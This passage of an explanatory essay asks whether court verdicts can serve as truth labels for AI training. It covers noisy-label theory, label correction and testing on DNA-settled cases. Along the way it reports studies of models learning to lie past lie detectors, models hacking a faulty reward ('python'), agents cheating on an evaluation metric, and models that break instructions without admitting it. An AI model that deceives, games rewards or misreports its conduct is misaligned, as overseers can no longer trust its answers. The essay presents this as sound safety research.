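| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the model cannot tell these cases apart, its average penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when it gives a 90% probability of guilt. Giving the correct figure of 60% raises the average to 0.55. If the labels recorded who was really guilty, the average penalty would be 0.67 for answering 60% and 0.98 for answering 90%. Training uses only the verdicts, so it pushes the model away from the right answer.

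More cases of the same kind would not correct the model's figure. With 100 labels, chance could put it anywhere from about 84% to 96%. With 10,000, the range narrows around 90%, to between 89.4% and 90.6%. Nothing in the labels shows that the figure should be 60%, because they would look the same if 90 of the 100 defendants had been guilty and the juries had made no mistakes.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. Zhu and colleagues measure the usefulness of noisy labels with a ratio they call relative signal strength. For yes-or-no questions, it is the labelled share's distance from 50% divided by the true share's distance from 50%, or zero if the shares are on opposite sides of 50%. Here the distances are 40 points and 10 points, so the ratio is 4. The best one-word guess is "guilty" with either set of labels, so a developer who only wanted one-word guesses would lose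 nothing, but someone who asked the model how sure it was would get a badly wrong answer.

The guesses also go wrong when the cases differ in ways that juries overlook. Suppose the witness saw the crime in good light in half of the cases and in poor light in the other half. Of the 50 defendants in each group, 40 are guilty in the good-light cases and only 20 in the poor-light cases. The juries ignore the light and convict 45 in each group. A model that reads every transcript will learn to ignore it too and estimate a 90% chance of guilt for both groups, when the true figures are 80% and 40%. In the poor-light cases, the labels have a signal strength of zero. The model will therefore guess "guilty" every time and be right for 60 of the 100 defendants, while a model that took account of the light could be right for 70.

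Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from noisy labels can avoid errors where the signal strength is zero. They also prove that ignoring the noise during training is close to the best that any such method can do. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise conclude that when the error rate varies from case to case, learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions.

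Even a simpler pattern of errors can prevent a model from learning to classify cases correctly. Suppose courts convict innocent people at one fixed rate and acquit guilty ones at another, and nothing else about the case affects the chance of error. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that if the developer does not know those two rates, the labels generally do not determine the best way to classify cases. This is true even if the developer knows what share of all defendants is guilty, unless that share is exactly half. A better training program therefore cannot make up for missing information about courts' errors.

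### When the label is a reward

These theorems concern classifiers, but developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program checks it against a reference answer or a set of tests, and training makes answers that scored well more likely. If a developer used legal findings as the reference answers, training would reward a false statement wherever a finding was mistaken.

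*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes. It uses a measure called J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, minus the share of right answers it rejects. In theory, if the errors are random, the model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Spencer's estimates of how often real juries make each kind of mistake give a J of 0.61. For the juries in the eyewitness example, J is only 0.04, because they convict innocent people almost as readily as guilty ones.

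Some language models can tolerate a lot of random error in training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training a small model on mathematics. Its score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But another small model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed all the test results for a problem. Reversing them 30% of the time lowered the average score by about 2 points out of 100, and the damage was much larger at 40% and above. The test set had only 90 problems, so the real losses could be several points larger. They also decided whether to reverse the results each time a problem came up, so the model could be rewarded wrongly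 on a problem once and correctly the next time, whereas a wrongful conviction in the training data would have the same wrong label every time.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the faulty reward came only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that such outcomes are hard to predict from J or from the overall error rate. So a developer who knew that 90% of a set of findings were correct still would not know how training on them would affect the model.

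Legal labels would probably not cause such a dramatic collapse. The model in the arithmetic experiment could earn a false reward on any question by writing a particular word. Errors in legal labels would instead depend on features of the case that a model reading the files cannot change, such as whether it rested on one eyewitness. Gupta and Joshi report that errors tied to particular questions either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The danger would be greater if a developer trained a second model on legal findings and used it to score free-form answers, because the language model might then learn that writing like a judge earns a high score.

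An error rate of around 10% in legal findings would not be unusual for training data. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in a well-known collection of graded mathematical reasoning. Unlike a legal finding, though, a solution to a programming problem can be checked by running it.

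### Saying what happened or predicting the court

A model could do well on legal labels by working out what happened or by predicting what a court would find, just as the players in Hart's cricket match could judge the game or predict the scorer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same two possibilities in a different setting.

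In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can watch only through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that the diamond seems safe, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the picture. The researchers want to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on the answers of people who have watched the video.

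The reporter could become a "direct translator", which puts the AI's own understanding into words, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answer until someone fakes what the camera shows. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

For a model trained on legal findings, the trial record takes the place of the video. Suppose a model had read engineers' reports about bugs in Horizon, which the jury in Seema Misra's trial never saw, and put the chance that she stole the money at 20%. Suppose it also put the chance of a conviction at 90%. If her conviction were the label, the model would receive a penalty of 1.6 for answering 20% and 0.1 for answering 90%.

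The same holds on average for any group of cases, because the penalty is lowest when the model's answer equals the share of labels that are "true". Courts sometimes rule unexpectedly, so an answer based on the facts can score better in a single case. But wherever the probability that something happened differs from the probability that a court would find that it happened, training favours the second probability. Christiano and colleagues say that training likewise favours the human simulator if their human labellers ever make a mistake, because the simulator copies the mistake.

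Even with perfect labels, the two kinds of model would receive the same penalties throughout training, and Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which kind training would produce.

A language model may also learn to predict what courts will find more easily than it learns to judge what is true. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, because they learn from human writing. That writing includes many judgments and news reports that state a verdict as fact.

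The difference would matter in everyday use, even in disputes that never reach a court. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord tampered with the electricity meter, and the evidence is thin but points that way. A model that had learned to say what happened might answer "probably", while one that had learned to predict courts might answer "no" because she could not prove it, especially if its training data had labelled failed claims "false". The tenant would have no way to tell whether the answer was about what happened or what a court would find.

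### Can a capable model see past its labels?

The main reason for optimism is that a model has already read about mistaken witnesses, false confessions and faulty drug tests before it sees the labels. It might mainly learn from the labels which question to answer, and could then use its own knowledge to give more accurate answers than the labels do. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

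Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the first large test of it in December 2023. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its error-prone answers as labels for a much larger model, and compared the result with what the larger model could do when it had correct labels. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

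On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

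These results would support using legal labels if courts made the kind of mistakes a small language model makes. Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters. In one experiment on science questions, they reversed some labels at random, and the students became far more accurate than their labels. When they used a teacher whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on the teacher, even though the teacher's labels were as accurate as the randomly reversed ones.

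A more extreme test added a sentence to each question that stated the weak teacher's answer and asked what the student thought. The students learned to repeat the stated answer, so the average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra term.

This last test resembles the datasets for predicting rulings, in which the judge's statement of the facts points to the label. A model can easily predict the court's answer from that statement, so training gives it little incentive to use what it knows about witnesses. Raw transcripts and exhibits would reveal less about the ruling, but they are much harder to obtain.

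Recent theory gives grounds for both optimism and worry about training on flawed labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that, in a simple mathematical setting, a student can outperform its teacher even if both have the same capacity and learning rule. Improving on flawed labels therefore does not always require a bigger model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the best teacher for a given student is not always the most accurate one, because a student absorbs some of a teacher's errors and filters out others. A court that was right 90% of the time could be a worse source of labels than an expert panel that was right 85% of the time, if the court's errors were the kind that models absorb. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the student's cases differ from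 those the teacher knew.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving known methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the team consisted of nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, and the gains disappeared in production.

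The 97% figure shows that students can recover nearly everything on some tasks, but the agents could send their results to an evaluation server and find out how well each idea had worked. In its technical report, Anthropic describes the approach as practical for problems with gradable outcomes, and adds that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure. A developer of legal labels would lack such a server, because contested events have no answer key, which is why the verdicts are needed.

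What any student model could recover is also limited by what it learned in earlier training. Burns and colleagues warn that their models may have met many of the test questions, or similar ones, in that training, in which case the labels only had to bring out what the models had already learned. A model may have learned that identifications in poor light are unreliable, but it cannot determine whether a particular bookkeeper moved the money in March unless its training data included the evidence. Weak-to-strong generalization could therefore correct some errors of judgment, such as trusting an unreliable witness, but not an error caused by a document that the police hid and nobody published.

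### Rewarded for saying what it does not believe

If a model can detect errors in its labels, training it on a wrong label can make it dishonest, because it may learn to repeat the court's mistake without believing it. Alternatively, it may come to believe the mistake.

A model trained to give wrong answers in this way can still represent the right ones internally. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever a question contained the name "Bob". They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, on questions without the name. The probe could also recover the correct answers to the "Bob" questions. Burns and colleagues similarly found that training a model on a weak teacher's flawed labels made correct answers easier to recover from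 its internal activity. The accuracy of a probe fitted with correct labels rose from 72% before that training to 78% after it, which was higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on legal findings and then checked whether it says what it believes. The evidence on honesty is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments in which researchers wrote the facts themselves and so knew when a model was lying.

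Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when data labelers prefer some lies to the truth. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

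A lie detector, a probe trained on 5% of the examples, then checked the answers. The simulated labeller chose the lie over the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, and about 12% of the time when the detector caught it. Cundy and Gleave used these choices to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compared GRPO, in which the model tries many answers and learns which ones score well, with DPO, in which it learns from fixed pairs of answers.

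| Training method | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (trial and error) | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO (trial and error) | 57% | 93% |
| DPO (fixed pairs) | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of the lies, and the detector missed most of these lies. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model could prevent this. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

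The closest legal equivalent of the detection rate is the share of wrong findings that a developer catches before training. Exonerations reveal too few to be reassuring. But most legal labels are true, whereas every example in this experiment paired a lie with the truth. By the figures above, the labels favoured the lie in about 18% of examples when the detector caught 90% of lies, and in about 30% when it caught 70%. Spencer's estimate that 10% of jury convictions are wrong is lower than both. In the eyewitness example, though, 40% of the labels are wrong, so a model might stay honest about most crimes and learn to say false things about that kind of case.

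The training method would matter too. Training a model directly on "true" and "false" labels uses fixed examples, which makes it closer to DPO than to reinforcement learning. The model would probably repeat errors about as often as the labels contain them. Reinforcement learning gives the model more opportunity to discover which false statements are rewarded.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was firm only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

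This suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more likely to exploit bad labels. But when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, the larger reward models, which learn to imitate the labeller's choices, were better at learning the preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger finished models still lied less because they were more honest at the start of reinforcement learning. A large model trained on court findings might likewise learn more accurately which falsehoods courts miss, and depend on its earlier honesty to avoid exploiting those gaps.

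They also found that a detector trained on one kind of data can do poorly on another. They trained a detector on examples from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark and tested it on Cundy and Gleave's questions. With Qwen models, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained to spot insincere answers about theft might do just as poorly on answers about tax fraud.

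MASK compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, so it could miss dishonesty in a model trained on court findings. Training on "he stole it" would change the model's answer to a neutral question as well. MASK would then treat "he stole it" as the model's belief and count the model as honest, even if the model's internal workings still represented him as innocent. Detecting this would require probes, or a record of what the model answered before training.

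A different approach is to reward candour separately. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method that it calls confessions. After answering, a version of GPT-5 writes a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Another model grades this report only for honesty, and the first model's admissions can't lower the score for its original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

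A court-trained model could in principle answer "guilty" to match its label and then confess that the evidence points the other way, but someone would have to grade the confession. OpenAI's grader could often check from the answer itself whether the model had broken an instruction. Grading a confession about Seema Misra would require knowing what the model concluded from the evidence, or whether she took the money. If the developer graded the confession against the verdict, it would be wrong in the same cases as the answer.

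## Ways of using legal findings that allow for error

A label can include the court that made the finding, the dates when the finding was in force, or a probability, instead of only "true" or "false". A developer can also keep findings out of training and use them only for tests.

An invented case helps to compare these options. In March 2008 a man robs a pharmacy in an American city and drops his cap as he runs. The pharmacist picks out a local man, Cole, from photographs, and in October a jury convicts him. An appeal court upholds the conviction in 2010. In 2021 a laboratory finds another man's DNA in the cap, that man confesses, and a judge throws out Cole's conviction and declares him innocent. A dataset that labeled "Cole robbed the pharmacy" as true in 2008 would have been wrong for 13 years, and the appeal would have seemed to confirm the label.

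### Naming the court

An attributed label applies to a statement about the finding, such as "In October 2008 a jury found beyond reasonable doubt that Cole robbed the pharmacy". That statement is still true after the exoneration, which adds another true statement about what a judge decided in 2021. Training on these labels never rewards the model for saying that Cole robbed the pharmacy.

Attribution also requires the developer to work out what each court decided. When American appeal courts review the evidence for a conviction, they generally ask whether a reasonable jury could have convicted, not whether the defendant did it. If the second court only upheld Cole's conviction on that basis, the label "Two courts found that Cole robbed the pharmacy" would be false, even though it attributes the claim to courts.

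Language models can do much of this checking. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave models the full text of court opinions and asked whether each opinion supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. All but one of the models were right more than 90% of the time. The models had the most trouble with claims that the opinion did not address. A model with that weakness might well accept the claim that the appeal court found Cole to be the robber.

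The main drawback of attributed labels is that they don't teach a model to judge the facts. If someone asked in 2015 whether Cole committed the robbery, a model trained only on attributed labels could reply that a jury thought so. The reply would be true, but the person asking probably wanted to know whether the jury was right. The training never rewarded the model for noticing that the case rested on one identification. Attributed statements can also mislead by omission. "A jury convicted Cole of robbery in 2008" is still true today, but anyone who read only that would think he was a robber.

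### Dated labels and CaseFacts

CaseFacts, the dataset that Putta and colleagues built from US Supreme Court cases, records whether a claim about the law still holds. Of its 6,294 claims, 2,885 are marked "supported", 2,909 "refuted" and 500 "overruled". An overruled claim states a rule that the court later abandoned.

Putta and colleagues started with expert summaries of 3,299 cases. A language model turned the summaries into short claims in everyday language, without names or dates, and a second model removed claims that the summaries did not support. They had a model write plausible but false versions of the true claims to serve as refuted claims. To find overruled claims, they had a model compare about 200,000 pairs of similar claims from different cases. It found 1,946 contradictions, and they used the cases' dates and outcomes to decide which were real overrulings.

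Two people then checked 638 of the claims. They accepted 90% of them but only 75% of the overruled ones (44 of 59), so changes in validity were the hardest thing to label, even in a dataset built for the purpose. The dataset also ignores legislation, so a rule Congress has since replaced may still count as supported.

CaseFacts deliberately leaves out phrases such as "the court found that". This is reasonable for rules of law, because a Supreme Court ruling largely settles what the rule is until the court overrules it. Someone who stated the old rule before it was overruled was right at the time. Cole's case is different because he was innocent throughout. If a developer copied the format and marked "Cole robbed the pharmacy" as "overruled" in 2021, the label would wrongly imply that the statement had been true until then.

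Attaching dates does work for claims about a person's legal status. "Cole stands convicted of robbery" was true from October 2008 until the judge's order in 2021, and has been false since. *norregel* (2026), which tests models on numerical values in Norwegian law at particular dates, has separate categories for outdated and wrong answers. Under that scheme, an answer in 2026 that Cole stands convicted would be outdated, while an answer that he was the robber would be wrong whatever the date of the question.

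### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia has more than a million articles about living people, so its editors constantly have to decide what they can say based on a finding. Under its policy on biographies of living persons, they must presume that accused people are innocent until a court convicts them. Cole was not a public figure, so before his trial editors would have had to seriously consider leaving out the accusation.

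Wikipedia editors change how they describe a killing after a conviction. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* explains that the article on George Floyd's death was called "Killing of George Floyd" until a court convicted the police officer Derek Chauvin of murder. Editors don't require a conviction for "assassination", because they treat it as an ordinary word and use it when the press does.

The policy is especially strict about categories, the tags that group articles by subject, because "category names do not carry disclaimers or modifiers". Editors may add someone to the "Criminals" category only if a court convicted the person, no appeal overturned the conviction, reliable outside sources reported the incident, and the incident is relevant to why the person is notable. A bare truth label cannot carry disclaimers either, so a developer could reasonably treat these conditions as a minimum.

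When two proceedings reach seemingly conflicting results and neither overrules the other, editors must explain both. The policy's example is O. J. Simpson, whom one jury acquitted and another found liable. Training data can record both results if each label names the proceeding it came from, rather than reducing them to a single "true" or "false".

These rules are meant to be fair to living people, and they would not have prevented the mistake about Cole. From 2008 to 2021 he would have met the legal conditions for the "Criminals" category. Under the policy, editors must also support claims about living people with published secondary sources, not trial transcripts or other court records. A developer who took labels straight from judgments would be breaking that rule. But a newspaper report that only repeats the verdict is no more accurate than the verdict.

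### Probability labels

A developer who knows that some findings are wrong can replace the label "true" with a number. Suppose courts tried 100 defendants, each identified, like Cole, by a single eyewitness. The figures are again invented and exaggerated, but these courts make fewer mistakes than the juries in the earlier eyewitness example.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 54 | 6 | 60 |
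| Innocent | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 70 people convicted, 54 were guilty, so the label on "Cole robbed the pharmacy" would be 0.77 instead of "true". The label for someone acquitted would be 0.20. The training penalty for Cole's case becomes a weighted average,

0.77 × (−log *p*) + 0.23 × (−log(1 − *p*)),

which is lowest when the model answers 77%. At that answer the penalty is 0.54, while an answer of 99% raises it to 1.06. With a bare "true", the answer of 99% would have had the lower penalty, 0.01 against 0.26.

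The appeal should barely change Cole's number, because the appeal court read the same transcript and heard no witnesses. The exoneration should bring it close to zero.

However, published estimates of false convictions in the United States range from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9, so Cole's label could be anything from 0.89 to 0.9997, depending on which estimate the developer believed. A group figure also gives everyone in the group the same label, so it makes the model less certain about Cole without helping it distinguish him from the 54 who were guilty.

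### Correcting for errors in the labels

Another approach keeps the verdicts as labels and changes the penalty. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed how to do this with two error rates. Let *a* be the share of innocent people whom courts convict and *b* the share of guilty people whom they acquit. Let G be the ordinary penalty when the label is "guilty", and N the ordinary penalty when it is "not guilty". The corrected penalties are

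for a "guilty" label: [(1 − *a*) × G − *b* × N] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

for a "not guilty" label: [(1 − *b*) × N − *a* × G] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the example, *a* is 16/40, or 40%, and *b* is 6/60, or 10%. The corrected penalties are therefore 1.2G − 0.2N and 1.8N − 0.8G. Of the guilty defendants, 90% have the first and 10% have the second, and

0.9 × (1.2G − 0.2N) + 0.1 × (1.8N − 0.8G) = G.

The average penalty for guilty defendants is exactly what correct labels would have given. The same calculation for innocent defendants gives N. If a model could not tell the 100 cases apart, training on the raw verdicts would lead it to estimate a 70% chance of guilt. With the correction, it would reach the true figure of 60%.

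Natarajan and colleagues reported accuracy above 88% on an artificial dataset even when 40% of the labels were wrong. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes a version that leaves training alone and adjusts the model's probabilities afterwards. Here that calculation would be

(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) = 0.60.

These methods require knowing *a* and *b*. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in using them and proposes a penalty meant to avoid it. If the developer in the example guessed that courts convict 20% of innocent defendants, the corrected figure would be 71%. A guess of 55% would give 43%, and the model would estimate that most of these defendants were innocent. All three error rates are consistent with 70 convictions, so the number of convictions can't show which rate is right.

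Using an average error rate can do harm, even if the average is correct, when the rate varies by type of case. Suppose that courts convicted 10% of innocent defendants in the half of cases where the police disclosed all their evidence, and 70% in the half where a detective hid evidence, so that the average is still 40%. Suppose also that 60% of the defendants in each half were guilty and that courts convicted 90% of the guilty defendants.

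| | Evidence disclosed | Evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Truly guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Convicted | 58% | 82% |
| Estimate after correcting with the average rate | 36% | 84% |

If the model can tell the two halves apart, perhaps by the detective's name, the correction makes its estimates worse for both. For the honest half, it moves an almost perfect estimate 22 points in the wrong direction.

*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) handles error rates that vary between cases by assuming that similar cases have similar error rates. This might work when the source of error is visible in the record, such as reliance on a single eyewitness, but a case file with evidence hidden from it can look just like a complete one.

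*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) instead uses several independent labels for each case to work out the error rates. Courts seldom supply independent labels for the same case. Cole had a verdict and an appeal, but both depended on the pharmacist's testimony.

Researchers have adapted these corrections to reinforcement learning, with mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. A correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the same correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

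Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a complete record of a checker's decisions cannot show which accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to audit a sample by other means. Their correction uses such audits, and in a test on a language model it reversed a decline in the share of correct answers. Similarly, nothing in the court record before 2021 distinguished Cole from a guilty man with the same evidence against him. For convictions, the closest equivalent to an audit is DNA retesting.

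### Testing on cases that DNA has settled

There are too few DNA results to train a language model on, but they could be used to test one. A tester would give the model the transcript of Cole's trial without the verdict and ask for the probability that he was the robber. The tester would then reveal the verdict and ask again, and finally reveal the DNA result.

In the invented group above, sensible answers would be 60% before the verdict and 77% after it. A model that jumped from 60% to 98% would treat the jury as almost infallible. After the DNA result, the answer should fall close to zero, and a model whose answer stayed high would repeat the verdict despite much better evidence.

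The trial evidence did point to Cole, so it would be unfair to mark the model wrong for rating him probably guilty on that evidence alone. The test needs many cases, including some in which DNA confirmed the conviction. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by labeling everyone innocent. Virginia's stored samples produced both confirmations and exonerations. A tester could then measure how often the model gave a higher probability of guilt to a confirmed offender than to an exonerated person. This measure does not depend on how many of each the test includes.

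Documents for such a test exist, at least for exonerations. In *Innocence Discovery Lab*, Ibrahim, Dao and Shah used language models to extract data from wrongful conviction documents, including files from the Innocence Project New Orleans. The tester would have to remove everything written after the trial, and lawyers' files on such cases contain a lot of this later material.

A model's disagreement with a court doesn't show whether the model judged well or badly. In October 2025 the University of North Carolina School of Law held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, had based it on a juvenile case in which he had been the defence lawyer. The real judge had convicted and an appeal court had upheld the decision, but all three AI systems voted to acquit. Without something like the DNA in Cole's cap, nobody can tell whether they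 weighed the evidence better than the judge or were too ready to doubt it.

A test should also check whether irrelevant changes affect the answer. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. Their early impressions tended to persist, and some decisions followed ideology or sympathy with the defendant. Assigning the models a background may have encouraged this. Even so, a tester could present Cole's defence before the prosecution's case in half of the runs and see whether the probability changed.

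A good score on DNA cases, which are mostly rapes and murders, would show little about how a model judges fraud.

### When the model has already read the outcome

A model trained on news from 2021 may have learned that Cole was innocent. Given the trial transcript, it could then put his chance of guilt at 3% and appear to have detected that the identification was weak, when it was only reproducing what the news had reported.

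*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes this happening with a real appeal over disability benefits. The researchers asked a model to predict the ruling from what was known two weeks earlier. When the model was given only a hint about the date, all five claims in its explanation described the court's decision, and one gave the date of the ruling. Legal predictions showed less of this on average than the study's other tasks, mostly because the models could draw on older precedents and the case's history.

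Memory may inflate a model's scores more on exonerations than on ordinary rulings. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, conclude that this inflation is greatest when an outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. Many exonerations meet both conditions. They also found a flaw in the usual check, which compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Four leading models seemed to rely on memory even though every question concerned events after their training data ended. Models know more about periods close to the end of their training data, and this can look like remembering the answers.

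A tester could change the names and places in Cole's case, but a model might still recognise an unusual detail such as the cap. Cases that never made the news would be harder to recognise. The Urban Institute withheld the names in its Virginia study, which would help here. A tester could also use only exonerations that come after the model's training data end. But the United States had only 97 exonerations in 2025, many without DNA evidence, so such a test would take years to build and would be out of date for each new model.

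### Fact-checkers and paid annotators

A developer who gives up on legal findings still needs labels from someone. The available measurements of other sources are not obviously better:

| Source of labels | Measured agreement or error |
|---|---|
| American juries | About 10% of convictions and 32% of acquittals wrong, by Spencer's rough estimate |
| Judge and jury at the same trial | Kappa of 0.38 |
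| Doctors reviewing the same malpractice file | Kappa of 0.63 |
| Annotators marking lies with the help of Italian judgments | Kappa of 0.57 |
| Annotators turning questions into database queries | Errors in 62% of a sample, in a study that Gupta and Joshi review |

These figures can't be ranked, because the tasks differ and agreement is not the same as accuracy. But they show that expert labels for hard questions are often wrong or disputed, even when the labeller has the whole file and nobody is lying.

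Professional fact-checkers have an advantage over courts because they can decline to call a claim true or false. In the dataset from *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, 60% of 20,871 claims were labelled false, 8% true and 32% neither. The jury in Cole's case did not have that third option. But the paper does not report how often two fact-checkers agreed on the same claim, and it acknowledges that trusted publishers make mistakes.

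For disputed conduct, these sources are also less independent of the courts than they seem. In 2015, a fact-checker or paid annotator who looked up "Cole robbed the pharmacy" would have found the conviction, the failed appeal and some news reports repeating both, and would very probably have marked the claim true. The label would have repeated the jury's mistake without showing that it came from a jury. An annotator could avoid this by reading the trial transcript without the verdict, but that would be slow. The doctors who reviewed malpractice claims needed 1.6 hours per file, and a trial transcript can run to thousands of pages. To find out whether annotators who work this way are more accurate than juries, researchers would have to test them on cases that DNA has since settled.
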